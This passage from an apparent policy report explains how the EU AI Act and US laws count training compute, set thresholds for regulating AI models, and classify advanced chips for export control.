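One of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, says that cumulative training compute covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission considers a complete list of these activities impractical because methods change so fast. It asks developers to account for all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what to count and what to exclude.

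The Commission's total for deciding whether a model counts as posing systemic risk is broader than the one its outside experts proposed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with exclusions based on clear criteria. The Commission uses similar wording for ordinary general-purpose models, so a developer may need to keep two totals for the same model.

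If a developer generates synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, the cumulative compute total includes the forward passes that produced it, even for data the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That reason doesn't apply to a developer's own output, but the exemption as worded would let a developer lower its total by publishing a dataset before training on it.

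The counting rules cover most of reinforcement learning, though the term doesn't appear in them. The weight updates count toward both totals. The model's attempts at problems are private synthetic data, so the compute for generating them counts toward the cumulative total, even for attempts the developer discards. The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores the attempts. It doesn't mention the compute for running the reward model, but the general rule suggests including it. On a strict reading, the narrower total includes only the updates. If the model learns from one attempt in eight, the updates make up 27 per cent of the arithmetic for generation and updates combined.

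If a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's total. A developer who deletes part of Llama 3.1 405B and continues to train the rest would have to count the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original. If a developer distils a large teacher model into a student with fresh weights, the teacher's training doesn't count, but the compute the teacher uses to generate any private data for the student does.

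Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing a model through methods such as distillation can save up to about ten times the training compute. They want regulators to allow for that saving when applying a compute limit. They also warn that such estimates come from experiments not designed for the purpose, which makes a correction factor hard to defend in law.

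Merging models raises a small double-counting problem. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a base model, fine-tunes two copies with 10²⁴ each, and averages their weights. Adding the full histories of both copies gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. But the developer trained the base only once, so the real total is 8 × 10²⁴. The guidelines don't cover merged models that share a base, but a rule about compute used should count each operation only once.

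The following account is for an invented model with 100 billion active parameters. It treats every model that generates data as the same size.

| Work | FLOP | In the EU's cumulative total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 13.5 trillion tokens | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating 5 trillion tokens of private training text, most of it discarded | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 4 trillion tokens of attempts | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
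| Reinforcement learning: updates on 0.5 trillion of those tokens | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Recomputation during pre-training | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Small experiments that only taught the staff something | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Safety tests and training the reward model | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The chips performed 1.46 × 10²⁵ operations, of which 1.02 × 10²⁵ count, so the model is just over the EU limit. Pre-training alone would have left it well below the limit. If the developer had published the generated text before training on it, the counted total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴.

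When EU lawmakers drafted the Act, the training stages after pre-training rarely changed how a model was classified. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute then. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that fine-tuning used too little compute to make much difference, although they mentioned a robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that compute rules often leave these methods out.

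It is unclear whether the European Commission changed its guidelines in 2026. Its download page dates them 18 July 2025 and, as of May 2026, listed no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes guidelines of the same scope but gives two different dates for them, both in 2026. The note mentions no new counting rules and gives the same figure as the 2025 text, 10²³ FLOP, as the sign that a model is general-purpose.

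### Estimates before training ends

The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model meets the limit or when it becomes known that it will, so the developer can't wait for the final total. Because developers plan large runs and allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the main pre-training run starts. In the invented example, the developer would have to include a forecast of the computation for synthetic data and reinforcement learning in that estimate, because those determine whether the total reaches the limit.

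If the estimate is below the limit, the developer still has to monitor the compute it uses during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after pre-training starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life. Nightly updates to a deployed model would therefore keep adding to its total. A developer might object that the recital refers only to activities "prior to deployment", and the guidelines do not bind a court.

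The developer must report its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, describe its method and document its assumptions. In the developer's best judgement, the estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could therefore be on either side of the limit. The duty to notify depends on the estimate, so a developer whose honest estimate is 9.5 × 10²⁴ does not have to notify yet, though it has good reason to keep its working papers.

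### The one-third rule

Many companies take a model that somebody else trained and fine-tune it for their own products. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It counts a modification that used more than a third of the compute behind the original model as an indication of such a change.

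For example, a company might fine-tune an open model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the company updates all the weights, both calculations use the same parameter count, P, so it would reach the threshold after training on a third as many tokens, or 5 trillion. At 40 per cent utilisation, this would take about 230 H100s a month.

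With 4.9 trillion tokens, the company uses 2.35 × 10²³ FLOP, or 32.7 per cent of the original model's compute, and is not a provider under the indicative test. With 5.1 trillion, it uses 2.45 × 10²³ FLOP, or 34 per cent, and becomes a provider. It must then document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. If the original had been a model with systemic risk, the company would also have the duties that apply to such models, starting with notifying the Commission. The compute in the two cases differs by 4 per cent, far less than the error the Commission permits in an estimate.

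The training method also affects the result. If the company trains only added weights, it needs about 4 operations per weight per token instead of 6, and reaches the threshold at about 7.5 trillion tokens. If the narrower total applies and the company trains an ordinary model with reinforcement learning, learning from one attempt in eight, it could use about 1.2 times the original compute before the updates alone reached a third of that original amount.

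If the company can't know or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold would drop from 2.4 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²², which the company would reach after training on about 700 billion tokens. The downstream company therefore faces a stricter rule when the original developer doesn't disclose its compute, even though it can't control that disclosure.

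The Commission chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would cover modifications of large models but miss equivalent changes to small ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a model already covered by the bill. That is 30 per cent of the bill's limit for original training.

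There is little evidence for one third in particular. The Commission chose it because it expects that much compute to change a model significantly, and it accepts that few modifications may currently reach it. Pistillo and Villalobos found that performance improved by about 2 per cent, a statistically significant amount, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning towards its limit when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. Neither fraction is a good measure of danger, because fine-tuning can also disable the safeguards built into a model's weights, as Ansari points out in the paper on inference.

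The rule also leaves a gap between the one-third test and the limit for systemic risk. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company fine-tunes it with a further 2.6 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk limit. But the original developer never reached that limit, and the second company doesn't become a provider under the one-third test because it added only 32.5 per cent of the original computation. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the fraction is only an indication.

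### How American laws word the total

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered any model trained "using a quantity of computing power" above its limit, but did not list which computation to count. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the models trained with the most computation, answers that question in the statute. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies to an earlier model. The Commission's counting rules leave the inclusion of reinforcement learning to interpretation, while SB 53 names it explicitly. But SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded attempts, recomputation or merged weights, so two careful developers could report different totals for identical work. In the invented account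 above, pre-training and the reinforcement-learning updates clearly count, but the text the developer generated in advance could be treated either as part of the training run or as preparation for it.

SB 53 also differs from the EU on modified models, as it has no equivalent of the one-third rule. A company becomes a frontier developer, the law's term for those with duties, only if it has itself used or intends to use enough compute to reach the limit. Lightly fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model does not make a company a frontier developer.

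The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted "computational operations" without listing stages of training. It also covered models that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, if doing so cost more than a set amount. Regulators therefore would not have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to assign to the student. New York later amended the act to follow California's more closely, so the June 2025 text is more useful as a drafting option than as a guide to current duties.

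The American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, but the EU Act refers only to floating-point operations. The difference would matter if a developer did much of its training in 8-bit integers, which chips handle much as they do floating-point numbers. The Commission's instruction to ignore precision applies to floating-point formats and doesn't clearly settle whether integer operations count under the Act.

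### How errors show

Comparing the two methods often reveals errors. An implied utilisation above 100 per cent is impossible, and the likely causes are the wrong parameter count for a mixture-of-experts model, missing chip-hours, or a peak speed from the wrong column of the datasheet. A very low figure suggests that the chip-hours include other work, the token count is incomplete, or the run went badly. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both reach about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, so a similar run at 10 or 80 per cent would need an explanation.

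One of the Commission's own examples, an unnamed language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours of training, does badly on this check. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For 6PD to give the same answer, the developer would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest number for any other language model in the Commission's list, 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, the count would be 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the utilisation about 16 per cent. The chips may have been running a teacher model for much of the time, or they may have been used inefficiently. Either way, the Commission's figure depends heavily on the assumed 50 per cent utilisation.

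Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence that a declared total is right than disagreement is that it is wrong. If a developer leaves out a separate cluster that generated attempts for reinforcement learning, its tokens and chip-hours are both missing, so the methods can still agree and the utilisation of the remaining chips looks normal. Erben and colleagues treat agreement as one way to verify a declared total, and discuss whistleblower protection and monitoring of large clusters as further checks. Chips that sign a count of their own operations might one day provide another check.

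These calculations need inputs that developers of closed frontier models now rarely publish. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that several companies had released reasoning models, but only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. For most leading closed models, outsiders have to estimate both model size and the amount of training data, so their totals combine the errors in both. The Commission can learn more through notifications, but the minimum it asks for is the estimate and a description of the method. To run the comparison itself, it would need the parameter counts, token counts, chip-hours and number formats for each stage of training.

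## Choosing size thresholds for training runs

After defining how to count training compute, rule-writers must decide how large a total should bring a model under the rule. Nobody has found an amount of training compute at which models become dangerous, so any threshold is a judgement about which models deserve a regulator's attention and how many harmless ones it is acceptable to burden as well.

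### From a purpose to a number

One practical way to choose a threshold is to start with example models. Suppose a rule-writer in 2025 wanted to cover every model at least as capable as DeepSeek-R1, a model released that January that reasons at length before it answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of gpt-oss-120B, a model with public weights that OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which is a year older than gpt-oss-120B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

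A limit of 10²⁵ covers Llama and misses the two newer models, though both are better than Llama at mathematics and programming. A limit of 3 × 10²⁴ covers all three, but also DeepSeek-V3, the less capable model from which DeepSeek built R1. No limit can cover R1 and leave out Llama, because training Llama took more compute. Changing the limit only trades wrongly covered models for missed ones.

The right limit depends on what the rule requires for models above it. Suppose that lowering the limit brings in 20 more models, one of which is dangerous. If a notice to the regulator costs a company €50,000 and a full safety evaluation costs €2 million (both invented figures), the industry pays €1 million for notices or €40 million for evaluations to give the regulator a chance to look at the one dangerous model. A licence adds delay, and a ban prevents companies from building the 19 harmless models.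 A limit for notices can therefore be much lower than a limit for anything stricter.

Knowing who can afford a run of a given size also helps in choosing a threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation and an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $14 million, 10²⁴ costs $1.4 million, and 10²² costs $14,000, which a university department can afford. These figures exclude staff, failed runs and experiments, but they show that each tenfold reduction in the threshold brings in a different kind of developer.

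If some developers may try to break a ban in secret, the threshold also has to be enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellite images reliably reveal a data centre equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In a month, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP and 1,000 can perform 10²⁴, so enforcing a ban at 10²⁴ requires finding much less conspicuous buildings than enforcing one at 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

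### The numbers in laws and proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set limits on training compute. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. Their agreement would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁴. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) outlines a mechanism for pausing large training runs. The other two, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), would each require a license for training above one limit and ban it above a higher one.

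| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Companion condition | What crossing the limit triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³, as an indicator | The model can generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵, as a presumption | The model is general-purpose | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | In force, limit under review |
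| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Lower limit for models trained on biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Further duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety plan, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
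| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | None | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | None | Ban | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | Ban | Proposal |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | None | Licence | Proposals |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | None | Ban | Proposals |

Limits with the same power of ten in different rows may not be equivalent, because the laws differ on which computation to count. Some of these limits are paired with a limit on cluster speed.

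The four proposals share a broad aim, but their bans start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, and they think the harm from setting the limit too high would be massive. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP considerably more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. Their ban would already have stopped R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Someone who puts less weight on the risk of extinction, or more on the benefits of such models, could accept all of their technical reasoning and still choose a higher threshold.

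Where there are two tiers, the upper limit is always a hundred times the lower one: 10²³ and 10²⁵ in the EU, 10²² and 10²⁴ in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, and 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ in the other two. This ratio probably reflects a preference for round numbers more than any finding about models.

The lower EU figure is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model must also generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10²³ as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, about 17 trillion tokens by the 6PD formula. An earlier draft used 10²², according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The tenfold increase spared many small developers from the duties before they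 took effect.

California and New York add a condition on the developer's revenue. Revenue appears in a company's accounts and is a fair guide to whether the company can pay for lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor guide to the model's capabilities. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and owe California only the lighter set of duties. A revenue condition therefore makes most sense for duties whose main drawback is their cost, such as publishing a detailed safety plan, and least sense for reporting an accident.

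### How many models are above the limits

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by about June 2025. Where it could, it calculated their training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data, or from the chips and how long they ran. For language models whose developers published neither set of figures, it used scores on standard tests as a guide to compute. Image and video generators have no such tests, so it used user preferences and how much computing power each developer had. The count is therefore more reliable as an order of magnitude than as a list of which models are just above the threshold. It also leaves out any model that a company trained and never announced.

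The uncertainty is larger at the lower EU limit. The Stack's July 2025 article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. The indicator therefore covered between 201 and 327 known models, six to ten times as many as the presumption of systemic risk.

Epoch AI forecast that the number of models above 10²⁶ would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. It projected trends in investment and in how closely developers cluster near the largest runs, then varied them in three scenarios. If "a few" means four, the count would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI doubts that 10²⁶ would still work as a regulatory threshold after a few years of such growth. The forecast depends on investment continuing to rise, but the European threshold of 10²⁵ already faces the same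 problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months.

A small office might be able to handle 200 notices a year, but reading and checking 200 full evaluations would require a much larger one. When more models exceed the threshold than the staff can review, the regulator in practice chooses which to examine by some other criterion, such as how well known the developer is.

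### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for these thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with capability and therefore with some risks. It is a single quantity that outsiders can in principle verify, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for precautions.

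The other candidates each lack at least one of these properties. The number of parameters doesn't reflect how much data the developer used. The number of users is unknown until after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm. The cost of a run depends on chip and electricity prices, so the same run could be above the limit in one country and below it in another. Test scores come closest to measuring what rule-writers care about, but a developer has to train the model before anyone can test it.

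In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the compute limit triggers a notice and an evaluation, and the evaluation then informs the choice of safeguards. They did not claim that compute measures risk well enough to determine how a developer must protect a model. Many objections to compute limits apply to more ambitious rules, such as a ban above a fixed amount of compute. A ban needs a much closer link between compute and danger than a duty to notify does, because it has no second stage in which a model can be shown to be harmless.

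### Where compute and capability come apart

The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects even the modest version. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. She also objects that compute limits do not account for the ways developers can improve a model's performance when it is used.

The instability comes mainly from better algorithms. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU's limit. The first developers to reach the capability would have had to notify the Commission, but those who reached it three years later would not. If the capability is helping people make a pathogen, the later developers matter more, because there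 are likely to be more of them and some will be less careful.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model improved results more than another very large pre-training run. This is an estimate, since OpenAI published neither model's total. If the estimate is right, regulators can't reliably rank models' capabilities by training compute, even among models that one company released in the same year.

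It is a much weaker objection to using a threshold as a first filter. Both models very probably used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the European rule would have flagged both. A threshold of 10²⁶ would be less certain to catch the newer model, because an estimate that puts it below the older one also puts it closer to that threshold, or possibly under it. Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary, since OpenAI could apply the new post-training methods at a larger scale.

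R1 and gpt-oss-120B are stronger evidence against the filter. Scher and colleagues describe both as near the frontier and estimate that each used at most half the EU's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. That limit would have missed both models while covering older and weaker ones. Anyone can download the weights of either model, so its developer can't withdraw it if someone later finds a danger.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, widens the gap between training compute and capability. When DeepSeek released R1, it also fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's outputs, which made them much better at mathematics with very little additional training. Pistillo and Villalobos give a tenfold reduction in compute as an upper estimate. At that rate, a developer could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reproduce much of what a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can do. The distilled model may be weaker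 outside the skills it was taught, but that may not matter for a rule about one particular danger.

Letting a model reason for longer when it is used does not change its total training compute, so no limit on training compute, high or low, can reflect the resulting gains. A regulator can account for them only in the evaluation.

Scope also keeps most narrow models outside these rules. A model that designs proteins might be dangerous at 10²³ FLOP or less, but lowering the EU's threshold to that level would not cover it, because the threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The former US order set a separate threshold for biological data. For a rule-writer worried about one kind of narrow model, a rule specific to that kind is more useful than a lower threshold for all the others.

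CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a think tank on European regulation, makes a legal version of the same complaint. The AI Act originally defined AI systems in a way that favoured no particular technology and depended on how people used them. Lawmakers added the compute limits when ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations. CERRE considers a threshold with only one dimension a significant departure from the original approach. A rule that counts training compute does favour developers who improve capability by other means. Whether that is a fault depends on the result, since a developer who gets the same dangerous ability from better algorithms has avoided the duties without reducing the danger.

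Together, these cases suggest that compute can be used to identify the companies attempting the most ambitious models fairly well, but that it becomes a poor way to identify capable models after a year or so. This supports using compute thresholds for early notice of upcoming models, but is only weak support for treating everything below the threshold as safe.

### Exceptions in both directions

The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the provider has to show that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. A provider should be able to show this for an old design trained inefficiently on a lot of data. A provider with a model near the frontier will find it harder, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced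 models.

The Commission can itself designate a model that falls below the limit. The criteria in the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, results on capability tests and the number of business users. The Commission could use this power to cover a model like R1, but officials would have to notice the model, gather evidence and make the case for including it. Above the limit, the provider must make the case for leaving its model out, and it has a strong incentive to do so.

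Caputo predicted in early 2025 that the compute threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The Act's description of a general-purpose model is vague, the Commission's AI Office has few staff, and officials can use a definite number to decide where to look. Designation works as long as a few well-known companies produce all the leading models, because officials can watch those companies. Caputo expected it to work less well if methods that need less pre-training let many more companies produce leading models.

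Later events partly support this. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported on an internal Commission document that gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still designate models under the criteria already in the Act, but a developer training a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has little guidance on how likely that is.

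A rule could use capability tests instead of compute, covering any model that scores above a set level on tests of, for example, programming or knowledge of virology. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject this for their pause mechanism because tests for known dangers can't detect a danger nobody has thought of, and because a pause has to take effect before the model exists. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. These arguments are persuasive for a ban on training, but less so for duties that begin at release, when the developer has a finished model and will probably have tested it anyway.

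A compromise is to combine several measures in one score. Ansari cites Watson's proposal for a weighted framework that includes sources of capability besides compute. A score with five components would probably have ranked R1 above Llama 3.1 405B. But someone has to choose the weights, and a developer planning a run can't calculate a score that depends on the test results of a model it hasn't trained. A single measure is still easier to apply for the first notice, and the others can be reserved for deciding what happens next.

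### How a limit ages

A hypothetical industry shows how quickly a fixed limit can come to cover more models. Ten companies each train one model a year. In the first year, the largest run uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each smaller run uses half as much as the one ranked above it. Each company's runs then grow fourfold every year, which matches the six-month doubling time that Ansari reports for the largest systems. The table shows how many new models exceed each of four kinds of limit every year.

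| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Fixed at 10²⁵ | Fixed at 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ in year 0, doubling yearly | One-tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²⁷ | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

A rule with a limit fixed at 10²⁵ covers only the two leading companies at first, but the entire industry by year 4. The smallest company's run that year is about one five-hundredth the size of the largest, yet both companies have the same duties. Starting at 10²⁶ delays full coverage by a little under two years. Older models also stay on the market, so by the end of year 4 the regulator would be responsible for 30 models under the lower limit and 16 under the higher one. The real numbers would rise faster, because there are many more small developers than large ones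 and most release several models a year.

A fixed threshold still has advantages. Developers can plan years ahead, and nobody can lobby for a change that the law doesn't provide for. It also permanently covers training runs that use at least a given amount of compute, which is useful if the danger lies in reaching some absolute level of capability.

A limit that rises on a schedule is nearly as predictable, but it depends on a forecast of how fast runs will grow. If runs in the invented industry stopped growing after year 0, a limit that doubled every year would reach 4 × 10²⁵ in year 2. That is above the largest run, so the rule would cover nobody.

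A limit set relative to the largest model adjusts automatically, so the regulator's workload stays constant. But applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which companies now rarely publish. It also makes a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. A company could plan a run expecting to notify the regulator, then find itself exempt because a rival had trained a much larger model.

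Any limit that rises has a more serious problem. In year 4 of the example, one-tenth of the largest run is 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times the largest run of year 0. A developer could repeat that earlier run with four years of better algorithms and produce a far more capable model without incurring any obligations under the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, because algorithms improve, a limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability has to fall over time, not rise as it does in the schedule.

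Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. It should rise with the frontier if the concern is that the largest models may have abilities nobody has seen before, but if the concern is an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, it should fall as that ability takes less compute to reach. A single threshold can't serve both purposes. A Commission spokesman described both pressures to Out-Law, a legal news service, in 2025, saying that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold already and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should be adjusted and supplemented with measures of capability, but didn't say in which direction it should move.

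A regulator can revise the limit in response to either pressure. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly, guided by a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a chosen level of performance with less compute than any earlier model, the panel would lower the limit. If the first model to reach that level took 10²⁵ FLOP and a later one took 4 × 10²⁴, the panel could multiply the old limit by 0.4. Because the tests are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit further by a substantial safety margin. They leave open which tests to use, and the choice matters a good deal because a developer can optimise a small model for a particular test without making it more capable in general.

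### The European review

The EU has a regulator revise its thresholds. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) directs the Commission to amend them as technology changes. The Commission does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that it adopts itself and that Parliament and the member states can block. This is much faster than amending the Act.

The Commission has put the threshold under review but apparently hasn't changed it yet. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported in 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that experts and governments had urged an update and that the Commission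 hadn't committed to one. In May 2026, the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ and noted that it was "currently under review". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions no change in summaries of the November meetings of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, and the Act's Advisory Forum.

At the growth rate that Ansari reports, the largest training runs would have grown about fivefold in the 14 months between the planned briefing and those meetings. The delay may reflect a hard choice rather than negligence, since raising the limit would release companies that have already built compliance programmes, and lowering it would bring in smaller companies, some of them European. Bertuzzi describes the review as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market and still give companies legal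 predictability. A rule-writer who wants both could put a default schedule for changing the limit in the law and let the regulator depart from it with, say, a year's notice, so that the limit would still change if the regulator did nothing.

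## Deciding which chips count

An exporter can usually tell from a chip's datasheet whether the chip needs a licence. Choosing which specifications to limit is harder for regulators, because a designer can reduce whichever figure the rule measures and leave the rest of the chip unchanged. US officials have changed their limits several times since 2022, mostly in response to chips designed this way.

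### Total processing performance and performance density

The main American measure is total processing performance (TPP). Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula contains a 2 because datasheets count each of these as two operations. In practice, an exporter can take the datasheet's speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply it by the number of bits. If the chip works in several number formats, the highest result counts. For the H100, the two main formats give almost the same answer:

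16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800. The speeds must be those for dense arithmetic, since the sparse figures would double the result.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon, count towards the area. Chipmakers use these transistors in processes of about 16 nanometres and below, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding a cheap die made with an older process to the package.

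### What each clause is for

The US classification for advanced chips, 3A090, combines the two measures. These are the limits in the January 2025 text, and the rules BIS issued in January and November 2026 still refer to 3A090.

| Clause | TPP | Performance density | What it is there to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any | Powerful AI chips |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Smaller, efficient chips that a buyer could combine |
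| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Mid-sized chips of moderate density |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Smaller chips of moderate density |

NVIDIA's L4, a small data-centre card, shows why the second test exists. Its TPP is about 1,940, well below 4,800, but eight of them have roughly the arithmetic speed of one H100. The L4's die is only 294 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6, which is high enough for clause .a to cover it.

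The density limit of 5.92 is about the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimetres, close to the size of an H100's. A smaller die with the same density has a lower TPP but the same performance per unit of area. The TPP floor of 1,600 excludes phone and laptop processors, which may be dense but are individually far too slow to reach it. It also leaves a gap, since a chip with a TPP of 1,590 is exempt at any density, and ten of them together match the theoretical performance of an H100.

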